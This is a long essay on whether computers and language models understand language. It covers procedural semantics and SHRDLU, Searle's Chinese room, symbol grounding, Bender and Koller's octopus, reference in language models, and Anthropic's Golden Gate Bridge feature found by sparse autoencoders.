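In the discussion after the lecture, the philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that conditions of fulfilment play the same part for commands as truth conditions do for statements, and that they lead to the same paradox. To understand a command, one needs some idea of what would count as fulfilling it. If what a computer did didn't fulfil its instructions, we would have no grounds for saying that it knew what they meant. Kenny's example of the paradox was the command "Fail to carry out this command", which you disobey if you obey it and obey if you disobey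 it.

Longuet-Higgins called this point "extremely good" and agreed that actual fulfilment can't define meaning. But he had meant that an utterance's meaning is the computation it specifies, even if nobody performs that computation or it never finishes. Kenny's command specifies a computation that loops for ever, and we can see that this is what the command means. He thought it intellectually cowardly to say that such sentences have no meaning.

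This deals with the paradox quite well, and it also gives procedures an advantage over truth conditions. Katz's two sentences, "One plus one is two" and "There are infinitely many primes", have the same truth conditions, but they are easy to tell apart as computations. Checking the first takes a single addition, while somebody who tried to check the second by looking for one prime after another would never finish.

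But the first half of Kenny's objection still holds. When the user tells SHRDLU to put the pyramid on the block, it goes through more steps if its hand is holding a cube than if its hand is empty. The command surely means the same both times, and the two series of steps share a result, which is that the pyramid is on the block. That result is a condition of fulfilment. Similarly, one program might find "a red cube which supports a pyramid" by starting with the cubes and another by starting with the pyramids, but it would be odd to conclude that the phrase means something different in each program. Longuet-Higgins could reply that the meaning is something more abstract that all these computations share. But it is hard to say what they share without mentioning what they are supposed to achieve.

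The biologist Waddington, who was also in the discussion, made a similar point, starting from evolution. He said that human warnings can include descriptions, even though animals communicate mainly in commands and it is attractive to think that human language began that way. For example, a warning about a snake with a black diamond pattern down its back may be called an instruction to run away from an adder, but it also describes how things are.

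The philosopher John Lucas also objected that a computer either does what it is told or hasn't understood the program, whereas a person can understand an instruction and still refuse. SHRDLU is a partial counterexample. When the user tells it to stack two pyramids, it tries, fails and prints "I CAN'T", so it can understand a command without being able to carry it out. However, it has no way to refuse a command.

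Thomason (2020), in *Language Dynamics and Language Instantiation*, offers a version of the imperative view that fits people better. A computer is built to obey, so it is a poor model of a person who hears "Shut the door". Thomason suggests that the instructions instead apply to the record of the conversation, the shared store of what the speakers are taking for granted. On this view, "Shut the door" would add a request to the record even if nobody moves. This also helps with statements, since the hearer no longer has to do anything in response. But Thomason notes that even a purely imperative language needs truth for instructions that begin with "if", because the machine has to check whether the condition holds.

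### How a computer's own symbols end the regress

A program might translate English into an internal notation, but Sloman argues that if the machine doesn't understand the notation, it is little better than a filing cabinet, which contains information but understands nothing. Translating the notation into another one would only require the machine to understand that one too, and so on forever, so "ultimately something must be interpreted as meaningful in its own right."

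Sloman thinks that ordinary computers already manage this, without any AI program. A machine-code instruction to add 1 to the number in memory location 177 needs no further translation, because its bit pattern directly causes the circuits to do it. In Sloman's simplest case, a symbol refers to something, for a machine, if it makes the machine's activities relate to or involve that thing, and an instruction denotes an action if it makes the machine perform that action. A symbol means that a condition holds if, in certain contexts, it makes the machine do certain things only when the condition does hold. For example, an instruction to stop if location 177 holds zero contains a simple symbol of this kind.

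The party program shows how this ends the regress. The question about Fred and Harry becomes a few logical operations, which become comparisons between numbers in memory. The circuits carry out these comparisons, so the last step is a physical process rather than another text.

Sloman then asks what makes 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false" for the machine itself, and not only in its manual. A circuit for "and" outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If we read 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", the same circuit outputs "false" only if both inputs are "false", which is how "or" works. We could swap the labels throughout and everything would remain consistent. So a machine that evaluates still has the problem the marker theory had with (Male) and (Female).

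Sloman's solution is to look at what the machine does with its truth values. Some machines can go back over stored statements, test them and discard the ones that fail, which connects "true" with surviving tests. In a machine with its own goals, the difference between true and false goes deeper, because true beliefs are generally the ones that let its plans succeed. Sloman admits that neither connection is simple, since the tests may contain mistakes and a true belief combined with a false one can lead to a disastrous plan. Still, this gives a better foundation to the demand for use, the third of the three demands on evaluation, because without some such use it isn't clear that a machine's "true" has anything to do with truth.

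Sloman's list of conditions for using symbols with understanding also includes building complex symbols from simple ones, drawing inferences, correcting errors, making plans and extending one's own language. Ordinary computers meet some of the conditions, and the AI programs of 1985 met a few more in a limited way. In his view, no existing machine met the condition that what it understands should *matter* to it, which would require desires and preferences of its own. A machine without them could understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but Sloman wouldn't put it in charge of a large company or a group of children.

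He refuses to say which of these conditions are necessary for *real* understanding. The everyday concept covers a cluster of abilities, and different people, animals and machines have different subsets of them, so asking for an exact boundary assumes a precision that the word doesn't have. That seems right as a description of how we use the word, and it fits the fact that SHRDLU is much better than ELIZA and much worse than a child. But it doesn't follow that all the conditions matter equally. A machine that can't tell true statements from false ones in even the simplest cases seems to lack something that a slavish servant has.

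### Fodor: what machine code is about

Jerry Fodor, who had helped invent semantic markers, became one of the sharpest critics of procedural semantics. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett describes Fodor's *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978) as a campaign against AI in general and procedural semantics in particular.

Fodor's objection starts from what happens when a computer *compiles* a program, or translates it into machine code. Machine code refers, at best, to the machine's own states, such as the number in location 177. So if the compiled code gives the meaning of "Fred arrived before Harry", then the sentence is about two numbers in a computer's memory, when in fact it is about Fred and Harry. Anyone who replies that the numbers stand for the two guests' arrivals is assuming the connection that a theory of meaning should explain, and compiling the sentence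 does not explain it.

A railway station could use the party program with trains in place of guests. The machine code could be identical except for the names it prints, so nothing in the code makes it about guests rather than trains.

Sloman's account doesn't refute this, because the reference he finds in simple computers is to their own internal states and to numbers. He conjectures that reference to the outside world is possible only on the basis of this internal kind, so he considers internal reference the first step. Fodor would say that the interesting step is the next one, referring to the outside world. John Searle's Chinese room is the most famous argument that a program alone can never do that.

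Fodor also used SHRDLU as an example in his essay on "methodological solipsism", which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. The essay defends a psychology that studies mental processes without asking whether their representations are true or what they refer to. SHRDLU illustrates this approach because the blocks it talks about don't exist. The programmer has arranged its memory as it would be if there were blocks. Fodor says that "all its beliefs are false" and compares it to a computer that dreams it is a robot. The false beliefs make no difference to the machine, because it responds only to the form of its symbols.

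Calling these beliefs false is hard to reconcile with his objection to procedural semantics. If SHRDLU's symbols refer only to its own memory, its "beliefs" aren't about blocks, so they can't be false beliefs about blocks. It is probably more accurate to say that SHRDLU's list of facts can't be wrong at all. A car's fuel reading can be wrong because there is a real tank with petrol in it. SHRDLU has no separate blocks that its list could fail to match, and the picture on the screen comes from the same program. The representation of a user's sentence can still be right or wrong, as with the five blocks that turned out to be four, because SHRDLU checks it against its own records.

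Winograd accepted the general point. In *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*, he credits Fodor with observing that a program that answers questions or holds a conversation isn't a theory of how words relate to the world. With such a program, "we have created another class of objects for which such a theory is needed." He didn't think this stopped anyone from building useful programs, and technical progress didn't seem to depend on settling it. Fodor's objection is a serious but limited challenge to the claim that SHRDLU understands. It concerns what connects the program's symbols to real blocks, and gives no reason to doubt that SHRDLU uses its list of facts to work out what a command requires and acts accordingly.

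### The database that nobody credits with understanding

People seldom say that a database understands their queries, even though it can do the sentence evaluation that is supposed to be so important. Suppose the party host keeps the arrivals in a database. The question "How many guests have come?" becomes an instruction to count the entries whose number is no greater than the number for now. With now = 4, the answer is 4, and it goes up when David walks in. The method is general, and the answer changes correctly when the situation or an entry changes.

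One reason is that a person usually has to write the query in a formal language first, and so has already done the interpreting. But some systems take queries in English. According to *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics* (Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat, 1995), William Woods introduced the idea of representing English sentences as procedures that a computer can evaluate in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and various systems for querying databases were built on it. The paper adds that nobody had precisely defined what these procedures meant. Published accounts relied heavily on how the programming language Lisp happened to run them, which somewhat weakens the view that the procedure is the meaning. Some researchers of the period were happy to say that such systems understood. Daniel Bobrow wrote STUDENT, a program that solved algebra problems stated in English. For his purposes,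 a computer understood a part of English if it accepted sentences from that part and answered questions based on the information in them. A database with an English interface comes close to meeting that definition.

People may also hesitate because they know how a database works, and counting entries doesn't look like understanding. Weizenbaum hoped for this reaction when he published ELIZA's rules. It was justified in ELIZA's case, because the rules showed that the program only matched and rearranged the user's words, without using their meaning. But knowing how something works isn't by itself a reason to deny that it understands. If it were, a complete theory of the brain would show that nobody had ever understood anything.

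A better reason is that the database only returns the answer. The host reads the 4 and decides to wait before serving the soup. SHRDLU, by contrast, acts on some of the values it computes, and people find it more natural to say that it understands "Pick up a big red block" than that a database understands a query. This seems to be a milder form of Sloman's point about a machine for which nothing matters.

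The most important reason, though, is probably that the database can do so little with the fact it has just worked out. It can count, list and sort the guests, but it can't conclude that David may have got lost, that the house is still quiet enough to hear the doorbell, or that there are enough guests for a game of bridge. Somebody who understood that only four guests had come could conclude all of these things.

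## The Chinese room and the octopus: whether symbols inside a machine reach the world outside

Even if a program could draw all of those conclusions about the party, from the lost guest to the game of bridge, the philosopher John Searle would deny that it understood a word. His argument covers every possible program, however rich its internal states.

### The man in the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) set out to refute the claim that programs like those of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale literally understand the short stories they answer questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked say he didn't. Schank's programs gave the same answer because they had a stored representation of what usually happens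 in restaurants.

1. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. A rule book in English tells him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and it identifies them only by their shapes.
2. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story. The characters he hands out are the answers, and they are as good as a native speaker's.
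3. He doesn't understand any of the Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either. Running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.

Block's lookup machine fails because its program is so crude, and a better program might succeed. Searle, though, allows himself "any formal program you like". The rules could tell him to write down the Chinese room's equivalent of BIT(dog, postman), evaluate it against a list of facts and base his answers on the result. Given a few million years, he could even work out a language model's activations with a pencil. A researcher could then train probes on his notes, or change some of the numbers and watch the answers change, just as with a computer. The answers to the first four of the five questions could be yes, and Searle would still say that nothing in the room understood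 Chinese.

Searle says the same about a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man could run it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese.

Searle thinks machines can understand, because brains are machines that do. Brains have *intentionality*, meaning their states are about things. In his view, this comes from the causal powers of the brain's biology. Other materials might have the same powers, but running a program doesn't supply them.

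The third step relies on how things seem to the man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might hold that a program can create understanding without consciousness. If understanding means having states that stand for what was said, the man's impression that the symbols are meaningless is weaker evidence against understanding than Searle assumes.

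### The whole system, or a robot

The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. According to the *systems reply*, he doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

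Someone might reply that the man in the room now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thinks they have nothing in common, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He says the only reason to believe that the Chinese subsystem understands Chinese is that its answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is the question in dispute. He also argues that if processing information were enough for understanding, a person's stomach might understand things too.

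Searle is right that treating good answers alone as proof of understanding would beg the question, but his point about memorising seems weaker. The man would write the correct answer if you asked him in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, but he would have no idea if you asked him in English. So he has information about the story that he can't access in English, and his sincere "I don't understand" applies only to what he can access. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, makes a related point about the original room. The man plays the part of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand what it is doing.

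The systems reply can also rest on better evidence than good answers. If the man's notes record who ate what, and changing that record changes the answers to match, we have a reason to think the system represents the story, and we have no similar reason to think the stomach represents one.

Searle's remark about "hamburgers" is harder to answer. We would have to explain what makes anything in the man's notes refer to hamburgers, rather than to trains or to nothing at all. Fodor raised a similar question about machine code.

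The *robot reply* tries to supply the missing connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* relates this to causal theories of reference, which hold that a symbol refers to a thing by being causally connected to it in the right way. Searle points out that the reply already gives up the claim that handling symbols is enough. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more squiggles, so Searle thinks the robot has no intentionality either.

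Searle's first point is fair. In the second, he again looks for understanding in the man, but the camera would connect certain characters with hamburgers whether or not the man knew it. The robot reply fails only if somebody inside has to be aware of the connection, and Searle assumes this without arguing for it.

### A dictionary and a water pump

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the worry about hamburgers into a problem that engineers might solve. He asked how the meaning of a machine's symbols could be "intrinsic to the system" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024) instead of depending on the people who interpret them. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem* and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese.

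A three-word dictionary shows the difficulty. In it, a dax is a small wug, a wug is anything that chases feps, and a fep is anything a wug chases. You can tell from these definitions that every dax is a wug and that wugs chase feps, but you couldn't pick out a dax in a field or even say whether it is an animal or a machine. A longer dictionary would only give you more words to look up. As *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) puts it, you would eventually come full circle without having learned a single meaning.

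Harnad's solution was to connect some of a machine's symbols to what it senses. The machine needs some internal states that resemble the shapes of things as they appear to it, and others that respond to the features members of a category share. It can then learn the remaining words from definitions. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Harnad and others asked how many words would have to be connected to the senses before definitions could supply the rest.

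Rapaport thinks that relations among symbols can be enough for understanding. He argues that a brain is as closed as a dictionary, because everything it receives from outside becomes nerve activity. We compare our internal state for a word with our internal state for a thing, never with the thing itself. If both states are inside one system, the relation between them is a relation among symbols, which computers handle well.

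Rapaport's example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. When her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "d-o-l-l" into her hand, Keller soon learned to copy the finger movements, but she later wrote that she hadn't known words existed. She learned several more words in this "uncomprehending way". Some weeks later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under running water and spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other, and Keller realised that the movements were a name. Rapaport argues that Keller had linked two groups of internal states, one for finger movements and one for things she already knew by touch, and that the first now served as names for the second.

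This is a plausible account of what Keller learned, and it explains how a word can call up everything one knows about water. But it doesn't explain why one of the two linked states was about water. The obvious explanation is that water was running over her hand, so her case seems to support Harnad at least as much as Rapaport.

Rapaport has another argument that works better against Searle. Even if understanding requires connections with the outside world, nothing prevents a computer from having them, as people do through their eyes and skin. So either relations among symbols are enough, or a computer can have whatever else is needed. Searle would reject both options, but his only reason for rejecting the second is his answer to the robot reply.

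### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and gradually learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

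The octopus can handle small talk, because most of it follows familiar patterns and the islander supplies the meaning, as ELIZA's users did. Bender and Koller predict that it will fail when the islander asks a new question whose answer depends on what the words refer to, such as how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear with sticks. The octopus has never encountered coconuts, bears or sticks, so it can't work out what would help.

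The argument depends on Bender and Koller's view of meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that they define meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, which are what speakers want to get across. The messages on the cable are only expressions. If nothing about the speakers' intents can be recovered from them, a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning.

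The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning, and either could be right without the other. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, which drops the prediction, the islanders may never notice the octopus, but its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. Conversely, a child who can't design a catapult may still understand the word "coconut".

The prediction has held up badly for language models. When Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 model, its continuations were no help. But in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that models trained on text alone often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), models can now converse fluently on virtually any topic, and the leading ones match or beat people on tests of graduate-level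 science, mathematics and programming.

Nobody has run the octopus experiment as described, though. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while language models learn from trillions of words, which presumably include instructions for building catapults. Many recent models have also learned from images and from human ratings of their answers, so their success isn't evidence of what text prediction can do alone.

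Bender and Koller also wrote that a model's use of language will "eventually diverge" from that of someone with real communicative intents. This prediction is hard to refute because it has no deadline. Millière and Buckner do report that models sometimes fail when a familiar task is worded slightly differently. But such failures also occur in tasks that don't involve physical objects, so they don't obviously result from a lack of contact with those objects.

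### What text reveals about the world

One reply to the octopus argument is that text contains more than bare expressions. People write about a world they see and act in, and this affects which words they use together and in what order. For example, they tend to report events in the order they happened. "Red" may appear near "orange" more often than near "green", because people compare similar colours.

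Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several experiments that looked for such traces in language models. Liétard and colleagues used probes to predict cities' coordinates from models' internal states. The predictions were better than chance, and larger models gave better results. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small maps made of text characters, with a few examples that connected positions to words such as "left" or "north". The model could then use related words that weren't in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the maps. It also produced good numerical codes for colours it hadn't seen in the prompt. The colour result is less impressive, because lists of colour codes are common on the internet and the model is less likely to have seen the rotated maps there.

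In a 2021 paper, Merrill and colleagues studied the question mathematically. They imagined a learner that sees no situations but can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If the value of an expression never depends on context, the learner can sort all expressions by value. It would put "2 + 3", "7 − 2" and "5" in the same group, and could represent each group by one of its members. But it would not learn that this group's value is five, so its groups would be much like Katz's numbers for word senses.

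If values can depend on context, even this may be impossible. For example, "x + 1" and "6" have the same value when x is 5 but not when x is 8. Two expressions may agree in every context the learner has tried and differ in the next one. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages of this kind, no program can sort the expressions correctly. This seriously limits what assertions can teach, but the proof concerns perfect learning of the worst cases, so a model can usually be right about English without contradicting it.

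A second proof, from 2022, was more encouraging. If speakers avoid saying what they have already implied, then "The postman was bitten" should be as pointless after "The dog bit the postman" as it would be after itself. An ideal language model would have learned this from its training text, so one could work out from its probabilities which sentences entail which. When Merrill and others tried a similar test on actual models in 2024, it picked out entailments better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. People often repeat and explain themselves, so a sentence may become *more* likely when the previous one entails it.

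At least some models placed cities better than chance, including on some rotated maps, which supports the reply's claim that text teaches models about the structure of the world. But it doesn't follow that a matching structure is enough for meaning. If you turn a colour wheel, the similarities between its colours stay the same, so you can't work out which position is red from the similarities alone. Something else has to fix that, as Patel and Pavlick's examples in the prompt did for GPT-3. More generally, philosophers have long pointed out that you can match almost any set of states to almost any set of things if you are free to choose the matching.

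In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets wrote the same things about "water". Training a language model on either planet's texts from that time would produce the same weights. But "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, so patterns in the text can't determine what the word refers to.

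### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that whether a word refers depends on where it came from. If ants happen to leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they haven't said anything about the mathematician Peano. But suppose a logic student called Luke texts you the same sentence. What he says is false, because Gödel proved this. Luke's only source is a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so everything of substance he believes about Peano is wrong. He still refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

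This is an application of *externalism*, the view developed by Putnam and Saul Kripke that reference can depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if they point at an elm and say "That's a beech", they are wrong. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because they rely on others who know the difference.

A language model's training text comes from the same chain of users as Luke's article. Bender and Koller argue that a model can't *learn* from text how words relate to the world. But if Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke has learned nothing true about him, perhaps a model's "Peano" does too. That depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, but they find it encouraging that language models use words in ordinary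 ways.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that the history of a word's use is not enough to settle what a sentence means. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Both uses of "bat" have a history, and the speaker's intention decides between them. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" also has several readings. They conclude that if language models have no intentions, there is no fact about what such sentences mean when a model produces them.

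This is a good objection to a view that appeals only to the history of words, but it is less clear that it succeeds against models, whose activations for an ambiguous word depend on the context. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" because its activations have the pattern that usually goes with flying mammals, and changing that pattern would make it write about cricket. Then something inside the model plays at least part of the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye reserve for intentions. They may reply that this isn't an intention, but then they need a reason other than ambiguity for requiring one.

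Millière and Buckner describe several ways a model's words could refer without the model having intentions. Koch argues that a model doesn't need the intention to use a name as others do, because its developers designed it to continue existing patterns of use, and that design plays the same role. Pepp thinks names can pass on their reference through mechanical repetition. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can also introduce new names, such as a name for part of a picture they have just drawn with text characters. A new name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from.

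No experiment on a model will refute the claim that history is enough for a word to refer. A convincing counterexample would be a word that was copied from people who use it to refer, but that doesn't refer when the copier uses it. A parrot that has learned to say "Peano" may be one. If the parrot's word doesn't refer, history isn't enough, and a defender has to say what a language model has that the parrot lacks.

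If the parrot's word does refer, then so did the word "boyfriend" when ELIZA printed a sentence about the user's boyfriend, which is awkward for anyone interested in understanding. ELIZA's word also came from someone who was referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish what a model's words refer to from whether the model itself refers to anything. Their argument may show that a model's sentences aren't like the ants' trail, but it doesn't show that any state inside the model stands for the boyfriend.

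### States with a function

Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, look for grounding in the system's internal states. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to refer to something outside the system.

- *Information.* The state has to carry information about the thing, possibly through a long causal chain. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense.
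- *Function.* Evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information.

Smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire, so it can't be wrong about fire. A nerve cell in the visual system that responds to edges has the function of indicating them, so it misrepresents what is in front of the eye if it fires when no edge is there.

Language models meet the first condition through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it. A model's training text connects it to things in the same indirect way. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to be a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Human raters compare the model's answers, partly for truthfulness,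 and the training adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so if a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, it has acquired the function of carrying information about the world.

They also suggest, more cautiously, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model such as Othello-GPT predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

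The argument is weakest where it relies on the raters, who can reward only what they believe to be true and may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Perhaps the training gives the model's internal states the function of tracking what raters like. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters are right often enough for truth to explain their approval, just as a prey animal's alarm state can represent predators even if most alarms are false. That reply works for simple facts, such as the capital of France, but is much less convincing where many people share an error.

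Here it is easier to say what evidence would count against the view. If a state carries information about some fact but changing that state has no effect on the model's answers, training can't have selected it for helping the model give true answers. Or suppose researchers trained one copy of a model on ratings for truthfulness and another only on ratings for politeness. If both copies ended up with exactly the same states playing the same roles, it would be hard to maintain that the truthfulness ratings had given those states their function.

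Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish understanding. In a post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. They also warn that the content may not match our concepts. A state that is active whenever dogs come up might stand for something that people have no word for but that matters for predicting text or pleasing raters.

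### Cameras, tools and what Searle would say

Many models of 2026 take in images as well as text, and some can also act with the help of another program. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this program a *harness*. It runs the model, carries out its requests to use tools, such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results back. A model on its own has to rely on the user's word that the dog bit the postman. If it can also take in pictures from the doorbell camera, they may show that the user was mistaken. Unlike SHRDLU's list of blocks, which described no real blocks, the system's record of the event can then be wrong about an actual dog, and the system has a way to discover the mistake.

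Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the grounding problem. A model receives a picture as another set of numbers. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The model would have a far richer source of information than text, but it would still learn from recordings of other people's contact with the world. Whether its states referred to anything would still depend on what training had selected them for. Similarly, connecting a trained language model to a robot that carries out its commands doesn't by itself change what the model's states are about.

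Seeing and acting matter more if they are part of the training. Some recent robot models learn from images, instructions and records of movements together. Training keeps at least some of their states because those states help the robot do what it is supposed to do, such as pick up the cup. A state like that has a function that involves actual cups, with no human rater in between. Tools also raise the question of which thing has the state. If a model writes "Four guests have arrived" in a file and reads it again an hour later, the record belongs to the model and its harness together, which is a modern version of the systems reply.

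None of this would persuade Searle. The man in the robot already received characters from a camera and moved its legs, and a search result would be one more batch of Chinese writing. But his argument establishes less here than he thinks. Its conclusion is that running a program isn't enough *by itself*, and people who appeal to causes, history or training can agree. As with the party program at the railway station, what a program's symbols refer to must depend on something besides the program. A robot that has learned to pick up cups has a program, but it also has causal connections to cups. To show that its states still aren't about cups, Searle would have to say which causal powers it lacks. He says only that brains have them and that finding out what else does is a question for science.

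## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: when an internal state counts as a representation

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding is about particular internal states, so applying it to a language model requires finding one. The best-known candidate is a pattern in the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes it along with many other features found in the same model.

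Claude 3 Sonnet is long out of date, and researchers expect less of the method than they did in 2024. But the bridge feature is still a good test case, because its discoverers tested it in several ways and philosophers have since argued about what the tests show.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Looking for concepts in single *neurons*, the units in a network's MLP parts, didn't seem to work, because many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature is a *direction*, a fixed list of numbers that the network adds to the activations in larger or smaller amounts, and if these directions overlap slightly. The overlaps cause some interference, but it is tolerable because only a few features matter for any given text.

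A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this packing. It works as follows.

1. *Record.* Researchers run the language model on a lot of text and save the list of activations x for each token. Templeton and colleagues took them from a point halfway through Sonnet's layers.
2. *Encode.* For each feature i, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ). Negative results become zero, so most features can be completely off.
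3. *Decode.* It then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. *Adjust.* Training changes the w's, c's, d's and b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first part penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. (This version assumes that every direction has length 1.)

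Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, and the autoencoder had three directions: (1, 0) for the bridge, (0, 1) for fog and (0.6, 0.8) for San Francisco. It could reconstruct the activations (3, 4) perfectly as 3 × bridge + 4 × fog, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 × San Francisco, with a total strength of 5. The penalty on total strength favours San Francisco, but the later layers of the language model may still treat the activations as "bridge and fog".

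The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but some 65% never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once. Its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Sonnet's activations, so they may leave out a good deal. For example, Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

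An autoencoder doesn't label its features, so to interpret one, the researchers had to read the texts that activated it most strongly and guess what those texts had in common. For feature number 31,164,353, it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Does the label fit?

If the feature stands for the bridge and not just its English name, it should also respond to other ways of presenting the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz mention "the colored bridge in SF" as one description that activates it. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

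The bridge feature also responded to pictures. Some features are active for almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that responded to a photo of Taylor Swift. Of the rest, the bridge feature was the most active for a picture of the bridge. This is the most impressive of these results because the autoencoder was trained only on activations for text.

A feature for famous landmarks in general would also pass these tests, so the researchers checked what else activated this one. They collected roughly 1,000 activations of different strengths and had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco sights, or to similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

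*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations occur on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is reasonable, but "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" then describes only what the pattern does when it is strongly active. The researchers also found it hard to measure how reliably the feature becomes active when the bridge does come up, and beyond the Wikipedia sentences they left this for later work.

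### Ten times the maximum

To find out whether the feature affects what Sonnet writes, the researchers used *steering*, which holds a feature at a chosen strength. At every token, they split the activations into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part it failed to capture, changed the feature's strength in the reconstruction, added the two parts back together, and ran the later layers on the result.

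When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally answered that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. When the bridge feature was set to ten times its highest value in the autoencoder's training data, Sonnet replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its beautiful orange colour, its towers and its cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, and the company's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how its replies began to focus on the bridge. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

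The researchers labeled the feature by looking only at what activated it. When they then activated it in a conversation unrelated to bridges, the output was about the Golden Gate Bridge, which is independent evidence for the label.

But the network may never reach ten times the maximum by itself. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go beyond a feature's normal range to get interesting effects, and that values as extreme as a hundred times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspect that large values are necessary because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would normally be active together. If they are right, the steered network was in an unnatural state not only because one feature was far too strong, but also because the related features weren't active with it.

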